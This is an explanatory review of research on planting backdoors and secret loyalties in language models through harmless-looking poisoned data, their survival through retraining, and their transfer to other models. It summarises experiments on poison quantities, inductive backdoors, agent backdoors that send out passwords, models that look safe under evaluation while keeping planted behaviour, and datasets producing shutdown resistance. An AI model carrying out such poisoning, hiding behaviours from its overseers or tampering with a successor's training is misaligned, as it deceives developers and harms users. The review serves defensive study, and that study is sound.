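# How hidden behaviours are planted in AI models through harmless-looking data, survive further training and pass to other models

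## What a hidden behaviour is and how training data can carry one

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data rather than from rules written by its developers, so it can have tendencies that they neither asked for nor know about. A hidden behaviour is a tendency of this kind that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. For instance, a coding assistant might write sound code for every customer but one, and its developer might never test it on that customer's files.

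Anyone who can influence the training data may be able to plant such a behaviour deliberately, even with data that looks harmless. The behaviour may survive later training, and it may pass to other models that learn from the first model's output.

### How a language model is made

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in grids called matrices and adjusted during training. The model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words). For any stretch of text, it uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next.

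Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. The developer runs text from the web, books and code repositories through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. This takes more text than any staff of human readers could check. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens.

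A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a far smaller and more carefully prepared set of prompts with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, or from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

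Much of the text in these stages now comes from other models. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make smaller and cheaper models or to move an ability from one model to another (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*). The student can learn from hard labels or soft labels. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 93%, "Sydney" 5% and everything else 2%. Hard labels contain only the text the teacher produced. If that text is "Canberra", the most likely case, training lowers −log q(Canberra), where q is the student's own probability. Soft labels contain all of the teacher's probabilities p, and training lowers −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

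One sampled answer does not reveal that the teacher gives Sydney a 5% probability. Soft labels show this immediately, but using them requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Hard labels show it only gradually, over many samples, but they require only the teacher's text, which anyone can copy into a dataset.

### Changing all of the weights or a small addition

When developers or researchers train an existing model further, they can let every weight move, which is full fine-tuning, or they can use a cheaper method that Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

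W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA is the same size as W₀. The rank r is small and limits how many independent directions the change can take. The constant α sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only A and B, so the number of adjustable values falls from d × k to r × (d + k). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 values instead of roughly 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction.

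This saving is why many experiments on hidden behaviours use LoRA. Their results may not hold for full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) raises this concern.

### Poisoning, backdoors and loyalties

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. This can create a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. A trigger may be a phrase or a random string of characters. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also describes triggers based on circumstances, such as signs that the model is working on a government's code.

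The condition keeps the behaviour hidden. If a model slants every political answer towards one government, testers will find out by asking it enough political questions. A backdoored model will pass the same test unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

A secret loyalty is an intentionally instilled, undisclosed tendency of a model to advance a specific actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal, which might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The definition excludes a model that speaks well of its maker only because it picked this up from web text, since nobody instilled the tendency intentionally. It also excludes a model that recommends its maker's products under published rules, since that loyalty is disclosed.

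Some hidden behaviours are both backdoors and loyalties, but either can exist without the other. A backdoor that switches off a model's refusals for anyone with the password favours no particular actor, and a loyalty can operate without a password. Banerjee and Aarne point out that both may be planted by the same method. In their view, the main difference is that a loyal model must be capable enough to work out for itself what would help the principal.

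Loyalties differ along two dimensions, which the research organisation Forethought summarises in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth is how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do for its principal, from performing one fixed act to using its own judgment. The examples below and their principal, a shipping company called Halden Freight, are invented.

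| | Narrow action: one fixed act | Broad action: the model's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation: a specific trigger** | When a document contains a certain reference number, the model reports that Halden's ships passed inspection. | After a Halden employee types a codeword, the model does whatever it judges useful to Halden for the rest of the session. |
| **Broad activation: many situations** | Whenever anyone compares freight companies, in whatever words, the model ranks Halden first. | In any task at all, the model watches for openings to help Halden, picks the means to suit, and holds back when exposure seems likely. |

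Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, instead use a single spectrum. It runs from backdoors with a fixed trigger, through narrow secret loyalties that favour one principal under a private condition, to loyalties without such limits. This is simpler, but it makes codewords hard to place, because a codeword is about as narrow as a trigger can get, while the behaviour it triggers may still be left entirely to the model.

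### How poisoned data can look harmless

A developer might read through a dataset before training on it, or have another model read it, and poisoned data could pass this check for quite different reasons.

Training items may each be harmless but together imply something that none of them states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of distance and direction between known cities and an unnamed place with a label such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one, so each statement revealed little about its location, though together they were enough to identify it. After training, the model could often say that the place was Paris, name the country, and answer questions about the food. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. In an inductive backdoor, the training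 items together imply the backdoor's trigger or its behaviour, which never appears in the data itself.

Text can also contain faint semantic cues, which are traces of meaning that a person or another model could in principle read. For example, ten thousand answers to everyday questions might never mention Portugal but suggest Atlantic beach holidays and salt cod dinners slightly more often than usual. No single answer would stand out, but a reader who compared the whole set with a neutral one might work out the link to Portugal. The closest real candidate is *Phantom Transfer* (2026), an experiment in which student models took on a teacher model's sentiment from general-purpose answers, even after the answers were filtered for mentions and hints of it. What carried the sentiment is unsettled, so this may not be an example of faint cues.

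Finally, data can carry a non-semantic signal, a statistical pattern that conveys a trait without any readable meaning. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384, that contained no reference to owls. A student model trained on the lists then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before, an effect they call subliminal learning.

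These differences affect which defences can work. In the first two cases, a more careful reader or a better filter has something to look for, but reading for meaning won't reveal a non-semantic signal, however carefully it is done.

People are poor at predicting how training data will change a model, even when the data contains clues. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict what behaviour various training datasets would produce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. A leading AI model scored 86% on the same 64 datasets, so much of the data presumably contained clues that the researchers missed. Such side effects can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset meant to teach business skills to Anthropic's Claude Opus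 4.7 that made the model more dishonest.

### Who could place the data

An outsider can publish text on the web and hope that developers collect it for pretraining. Some public datasets are little more than lists of web addresses, and NIST warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change their content. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a single security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, gave users a way around the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by putting text into public code repositories that went into its training. But an outsider can't be sure that the text will survive filtering or, if it does, that it will shift the model in the intended direction. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray" and say it is unclear whether such an indirect method could instil a sophisticated loyalty.

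Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may use demonstrations and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom could add poisoned data. Many developers also start from a model that a third party has already trained, and NIST notes that such a model can contain a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that customers see little of this history, whether the third party used fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation.

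Insiders are best placed to tamper with training data. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access, and someone with that access can also learn how the company screens its data. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web text. Senior executives may also have the authority to override security controls.

Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, while Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* attributes the greatest risk from secret loyalties to the leaders of AI projects. These judgments are closer than they seem, because a state may well recruit an insider, and a less likely attacker with better access can still be more dangerous.

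A hidden behaviour could also come from a model that generates training data, possibly without anyone intending it. Cloud and colleagues warn that if a model is misaligned at some point in its development, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not want, it could pass the misalignment to later versions through its output, even after the developer removes the overt signs. Banerjee and Aarne add that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training on purpose, though they judged in June 2026 that current models probably could not manage it.

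### Why a lasting loyalty needs more than planting

Placing the data achieves, at best, planting, which means that the model has the behaviour at the end of that round of training. This might be enough for a single act of sabotage. A loyalty meant to serve its principal for years also needs persistence, the survival of a planted behaviour through later training that does not aim to preserve it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a twelve-month training run in which the attacker poisons the data in month nine. The developer, unaware of the loyalty, then trains the model for three more months, which may remove it. The attacker can't avoid this by waiting until training ends, because companies keep training leading models after release. The essay concludes that the attacker would have to make the model actively resist change, which requires much more of the poisoned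 data than planting the loyalty alone.

Even a loyalty that survives every update is lost when the company retires the model. It can outlast the model through transfer, in which a behaviour passes from one model to another that trains on its outputs. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a deliberate version, in which each generation of secretly loyal systems designs the next to share the loyalty. Distillation might achieve part of this without any intent on the model's side, if its ordinary outputs carry the trait. An attacker with permanent access could instead plant the loyalty in each new model, but would risk getting caught each time.

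## Poisoning experiments: how little data is needed and how harmless it can look

To plant a behaviour during pretraining, an outsider must first get text into the data. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was practical and cheap. An attacker could buy domains that a dataset lists, a risk NIST warns about, or edit a source that developers were known to use, such as Wikipedia, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues recount in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Buying domains would cost about $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million captioned images, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). Editing Wikipedia could have affected up to 6.5% of its tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, as Souly, Rando and colleagues note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number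 of Poison Samples* (2025).

Whether such amounts matter depends on how much poisoned data an attack requires. Researchers used to express this as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, showed in 2024 that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data could create several kinds of backdoor. If every model required 0.1%, large models would be comparatively safe, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights would train on 260 billion tokens, and the attacker would have to supply 260 million of them.

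### Counting documents instead of percentages

Souly and colleagues tested the percentage assumption by pretraining models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and then random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. To separate the effect of model size from that of data, they also trained the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, training 72 models in all.

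The researchers measured success with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Each model continued passages of ordinary text with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

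The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with each model's training data, at 20 tokens per weight, and shows how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of that data.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents | Documents that would fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
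| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it from poisoning. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Another likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so no amount of it directly contradicts the poisoned documents by showing the trigger followed by normal writing.

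A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Here the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. They also inserted the same poison about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and near the very end. It worked equally well each time, regardless of how much clean text the model had already trained on. However, poison packed densely into a few batches took more examples to work. The researchers suspect this is because the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch delivers many examples in a single update.

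Fine-tuning gave the same picture. The team planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these runs:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. Each further poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth and so pushes the success rate towards 1. The size of the dataset hardly matters: by this formula, an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poisoned ones for the same result. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit their data too.

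These results don't show that 250 documents could plant a loyalty, because producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can have, and switching language is not much harder. In a test by Lamerton and Roger, a backdoor with a fixed trigger reached almost 100% activation in under 1,000 training samples. A narrow loyalty trained under the same conditions took hold far more slowly, which they attribute to the behaviour's complexity. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

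The tested models, which had up to 13 billion weights, were also much smaller than the one in NIST's example, which has 520 billion and would need 11 trillion training tokens. In that much data, 250 poisoned documents would make up about one token in 26 million. The trend across the tested models gives no sign that this would be too few, but it may not continue to that size. Souly and colleagues also did not put their models through realistic post-training, and further fine-tuning removed much of the effect in small trials.

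### Where the share still matters

The count rule is a finding about backdoors, and it does not carry over to damage that affects everything a model writes. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupt, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ followed a power law in the corrupt share ε:

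Δ ≈ C ε^a

The constants C and a varied with model size and training length. In the simplest theory, a would be 2, because a small corrupt share ε shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that models learn much of what they know from rare examples, which breaks the smoothness the simple theory assumes. For an attacker, the practical difference from a backdoor is that clean text competes with the poison, since both affect the same predictions.

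A general lean towards one company falls between these cases. It has no trigger, and ordinary text about the company works against it. Graf and colleagues planted such leans in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, using three pairs of rivals, including Boeing and Airbus. Short passages praising the attacker's choice made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The researchers swapped the names in sentences that favoured one rival and checked which version the model gave the higher probability. The poison clearly shifted the models towards the attacker's choice, and at a given share of poisoned tokens the shift was about as strong in large models as in small ones.

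This doesn't settle whether a lean depends on the share of poisoned data or the total amount. The larger models trained on more text, so at a fixed share they also received more poison. For the largest model, even 0.001% comes to about 520,000 tokens, more than Souly and colleagues used in any of their 250-document runs. The lean also weakened after instruction tuning, most of all in the larger models.

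Graf and colleagues also asked whether poison that an outsider posts online would reach a model, which most earlier experiments assumed. They replaced real reader comments in stored copies of web pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the kind of processing that developers use. They estimated a 0.13% chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page would end up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They ruled out online advertisements because the content of ads does not appear in the text that crawlers collect.

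### Teaching a response that is not in the data

In all of these experiments, the poisoned text displayed the behaviour it was meant to plant, so a search for gibberish or odd praise of Boeing could have found it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to give secret responses to secret prompts without including either in the training data.

Their method relies on how training changes the weights. For any piece of text, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Call the gradient for a piece of poisoned text g_p, the gradient for the secret g_s, and the step size η. One step on the poisoned text changes the weights by −ηg_p, and this changes the loss on the secret by approximately

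−η (g_s · g_p)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Training on the poisoned text alone then lowers the loss on the secret, making the secret response more probable. Bouaziz and colleagues searched for token sequences whose gradients lined up as closely as possible with the gradient for the secret. They calculated these gradients on their own model and tested the poison on new models trained from different random starting weights. The poison still worked, even though the new models had different gradients, but the attacker had to know the new model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens.

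The new models had 135 million, 360 million or 1.4 billion weights, and the poison made up less than 0.005% of their training tokens. The researchers counted a success when a token of the secret response appeared among a model's 20 most probable next tokens. An unpoisoned model would succeed about once in 2,500 tries, because the vocabulary has 49,136 tokens. The 1.4-billion-weight model matched the secrets so well that the probability of doing as well by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison did not noticeably lower scores on standard benchmarks. Putting the secret into the data directly still worked better than the indirect method.

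The purpose was defensive: someone who publishes a dataset could use a secret response to prove that a company had trained on it. A statistical trace is enough for that. An attacker would need more, because a token among the 20 most probable is often not the one the model writes, and the secrets were random tokens with no meaning. The poisoned text may also look suspicious, because the search rewarded only the match between gradients, not readability. *Winter Soldier* shows that a model can be taught a target that is absent from its training data, at small scale and for an arbitrary string. It does not show whether the same method could produce a disposition, or whether the result would last through post-training.

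### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

Poisoned data can also be readable and true, with each item harmless on its own. In one experiment in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025), a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. Another experiment used 90 facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music and his daily habits. No single fact was objectionable or enough to identify him.

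Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned it on 90 such facts and then asked for its name, birthplace, year of birth and parents' names. After two passes through the data, 71% of the answers matched Hitler, rising to 99% after five.

They also made a conditional version, in which the facts carried a formatting tag and the training data included ordinary assistant answers without it. The persona then appeared in 60% of answers to questions with the tag. This is an inductive backdoor because the trigger is visible in the data, but no training item contains an instruction to be Hitler.

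Betley and colleagues went further and left out the trigger as well. They used the *Terminator* films, in which the same character is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. They fine-tuned a model on only the protector's aims. When they told the model it was the year of the first film, it adopted the killer's aims instead. A person checking the training data would have found a machine that protects people and no mention of that year.

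Berczi and colleagues explain the wider change in the model's behaviour as a competition between two hypotheses. The training data could be the product of 90 unrelated quirks, or of one persona that accounts for them all. The persona starts out very improbable, but each fact makes it slightly more probable. Memorisation can't explain the change, because a model that had merely memorised 90 answers would repeat them when asked those 90 questions and otherwise behave as before.

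This can add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the persona starts with odds of one to a million, and that it is five times as likely as an ordinary assistant to give each answer. After k answers the odds are 5^k/1,000,000. They are about 0.4 after eight answers and about 2 after nine, so the ninth answer makes the persona more likely than the ordinary assistant.

The model can do this only because it learned the persona in pretraining, which included plenty of text about Hitler's views. The poison only has to make that knowledge relevant, without describing the views itself, so a small dataset can have broad effects. This reliance on pretraining may also limit the method, because the model may not have learned such a ready-made character for an obscure company or official.

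Berczi and colleagues found some evidence of such a limit when they put the facts in the prompt instead of training the model on them. About six facts were enough to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answer as Hitler half the time, and the *Terminator* material also worked in a prompt. But three of the original datasets (bird names, Israeli dishes and former German names of cities) had almost no effect in a prompt, even with 90 examples. The researchers suggest that these datasets do not point to a sufficiently coherent character.

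Fine-tuning on the city names does work, however. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports a replication on Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model. The training data only paired numbers with city names such as Danzig and contained no nationalist text, but the fine-tuned model brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history without being asked about them. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out associations that a prompt does not, so prompting experiments may understate what a dataset would do in training. The result also counts against the view of Berczi and colleagues that prompting and fine-tuning act on the same underlying beliefs in the model, or at least shows that the two are not interchangeable.

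Without a trigger, a persona this conspicuous would soon be noticed. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning may not confine the bad behaviour to the trigger, and that adding a term to the training objective confined it much better. An attacker who can only add data cannot change the training objective, and would have to rely on contrasting examples, like the untagged answers of Berczi and colleagues. These examples make the dataset larger and give a reader more to notice.

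The plain version of the Hitler experiment used only the 90 facts, while a developer would usually mix new data with a great deal of other material. Minder and colleagues consider training on narrow data alone an unrealistic stand-in for full training, an argument that *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) takes up. The count rule of Souly and colleagues suggests that such dilution might not matter much, but they tested it on backdoors whose behaviour was in the data. Dilution might affect an inductive backdoor more, because ordinary assistant answers are evidence against the persona, while ordinary text is not evidence against a meaningless trigger.

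### Correct answers with altered reasoning

The persona experiments used data that looked odd as a collection, even if each item was harmless. Poisoned data is easier to hide in training sets for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many developers train these models on public collections of questions, worked solutions and final answers. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the worked solutions in part of such a collection, leaving the questions unchanged and the answers correct.

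The planted behaviour appeared on subjects that the training data did not cover. In one example, altered solutions to organic chemistry problems led a model to give biased recommendations when users asked about online privacy. Other versions introduced conceptual errors or security flaws in code. Across models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. An earlier attack by other researchers, which also kept the responses clean but used a topic as its trigger, succeeded 5–15% of the time.

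Training on the poisoned datasets also improved scores on mathematics and science benchmarks by 10–15%, so a developer who judged the data by those scores would have a reason to keep it. Checking the final answers would not reveal the poisoning, because the planted material is in the reasoning. Automated reviewers could detect it there, but only by also rejecting a good deal of clean data. The poisoning is therefore less well hidden than an inductive backdoor.

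The behaviours were still fixed in advance, such as recommending one product, and did not require the model to judge what would help anyone. The attack also works only if a developer chooses to download the dataset. This is plausible for small companies and independent researchers, but less plausible for a leading laboratory that produces its own data. Some of the reasoning datasets most popular with the smaller developers are downloaded more than 10,000 times a month.

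### Finding harmless-looking datasets by search

Until recently, researchers found datasets with surprising effects through ingenuity or by accident, and the known examples numbered in the dozens. Ye and colleagues automated the search, looking for datasets that would produce a chosen behaviour, resemble ordinary post-training data and give a reader no reason to expect the result. They found 6,575, each with about 150 examples, for eight behaviours that included resisting shutdown and preferring an academic career. A model trained on one of these datasets, which consisted of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

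The search used a single small model with 1.7 billion weights, so the datasets' effects might have depended on a quirk of that model. Ye and colleagues therefore trained five other models on every dataset, the largest with 14 billion weights. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became more common in all five, which suggests that the effects come mostly from the data. But only 53% of datasets worked in all five models when three AI reviewers had all failed to predict the behaviour, compared with 84% when the reviewers had predicted it correctly.

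These numbers include any statistically clear increase in a behaviour, even a small one. Ye and colleagues describe many of the rates as modest, and some effects disappeared when they trained a model on the same data again. Most of the datasets also changed more than one behaviour, which would give a developer more chances to notice an attack. None of the eight behaviours depended on a secret trigger, so ordinary testing could find them.

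## Retraining experiments: which planted behaviours survive further training

Developers rarely use a model exactly as an attacker left it. A behaviour planted in pretraining has to survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a company that downloads another firm's model usually trains it again for its own purposes. In retraining experiments, researchers imitate this by planting a behaviour, training the model further, and comparing how often the behaviour appears with and without the trigger. A careful experiment also gives the trigger to a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data, in case the trigger alone confuses it.

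### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues established the design for later experiments in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the next. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker, which made them produce a hostile phrase. These models stood in for one that behaves well while its developer tests it and differently once it is in use.

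The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering. The backdoors in this second group remained especially persistent even after the researchers trained the models to answer without the written reasoning.

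Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find. People who do not know the trigger can only find other prompts that set off the behaviour, such as prompts that nearly match the trigger. Training on those prompts may remove the behaviour altogether, or it may teach the model to distinguish the real trigger from imitations, as happened with some of the models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because the models looked well behaved in evaluation but kept the planted behaviour.

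In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues firmly established a backdoor before safety training by fine-tuning directly on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) doubted that a real attacker would have access at that point, and in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* they poisoned the pretraining data instead.

### Poison that starts in pretraining

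Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the data. They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. They then applied supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

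| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Appeared on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the private text in the prompt | Yes | In models above 1 billion weights, leaked more than a known hand-written attack did on clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false comparison as fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

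The gibberish backdoor survived even when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the data. The third attack failed, which appears to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour, since they had trained on only about 5% of the data used in a full run of the same design. The poison still had some effect, because these models often wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present.

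*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points to another explanation. Corrupting 2% of the refusal examples used in supervised fine-tuning was enough to make the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. DPO on clean data then deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes, with a reward model scoring answers with and without the trigger about the same. In both studies the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, and the later training contained many harmful requests with good answers but without the trigger. Training on requests so similar to those that activate the backdoor probably has a better chance of overwriting it than training on unrelated tasks.

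Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned them into agents, models that operate a computer by issuing commands. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary feature of file paths on a particular company's machines, so the company's own staff would supply it unknowingly.

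With poison at 0.1% of the pretraining data, the backdoor hardly showed after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents work. It emerged when supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string as the trigger, the rate ended at 10.5%. Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. Poisoned models also matched clean models on tests of ability.

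Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. The 92.7% success rate could therefore correspond to a rate as low as 8% on a single attempt. This generous count is defensible because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once, but the figure can't be compared with those from studies that count a single attempt.

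The model's action in this experiment is fixed, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time. So a backdoor can give its owner a good deal of flexibility even if the model exercises no judgment.

### Why a conditional behaviour can last

A simplified model shows why further training might leave a backdoor alone. Write the model's output on an input x as

z(x) = b(x) + g(x) h(x)

where b is the ordinary answer, h is what the planted behaviour adds, and g is a gate with a value between 0 and 1. The gate is near 1 when the trigger is present and near 0 otherwise. Let L be the training loss and θ the weights that produce h. By the chain rule, the gradient that would correct those weights is

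∂L/∂θ = g(x) · (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L/∂z

The gate g multiplies the whole expression, so if g is 0.001 on ordinary text, an ordinary training example pushes against the planted behaviour a thousandth as hard as an example in which the behaviour shows fully. If the gate has the usual S-shaped form, g = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), ordinary text hardly changes the gate either, because its slope, g(1 − g), is also about 0.001.

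An unconditional trait has g = 1 everywhere, so training corrects it at full strength whenever it makes an answer worse than the one in the training data. A model that inserts praise of one company into all its answers would quickly stop doing so if its developer trained it on answers without such praise.

The same expression explains the effect of adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*. A near miss is an input on which the gate is partly open, say g = 0.5, so the gradient is large. Training can reduce the loss by weakening h, which removes the behaviour, or by closing the gate on that input, which leaves the model's response to the real trigger unchanged.

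Further training can correct an unconditional trait only if it covers the situations where the trait shows. The product preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted had no trigger, yet they survived fine-tuning and DPO. General conversation data seldom includes comparisons between printer brands, so the topic itself probably acted like a trigger, keeping the preferences from showing during training. The biases towards one company that Graf and colleagues planted did weaken during instruction tuning, so a narrow topic protects a trait only partially at best.

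The second correction is more serious. The toy model gives the planted behaviour its own weights, but in a real network the same weights contribute to many behaviours. Training changes them to improve the ordinary answer b, and no factor of g limits that change, so the planted behaviour can drift as a side effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a study by Lasnier and colleagues of backdoors that switch a model's language. The attention heads (components that move information between tokens) activated by the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. Ordinary training that adjusts those heads will also change the backdoor, though not necessarily weaken it. Common training algorithms also rescale each weight's step by the usual size of its gradient, so a small gradient does not always mean a small change.

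### Survival in software-engineering agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how far such drift goes in agents that repair software. In their scenario, an attacker supplies a model and an unsuspecting developer trains it further. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models so that a particular comment in a program made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. The developer's training was 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful repairs, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for resolving software problems. Neither stage contained the trigger comment.

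The researchers tested each model on 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger, with one attempt at each.

| Model size | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

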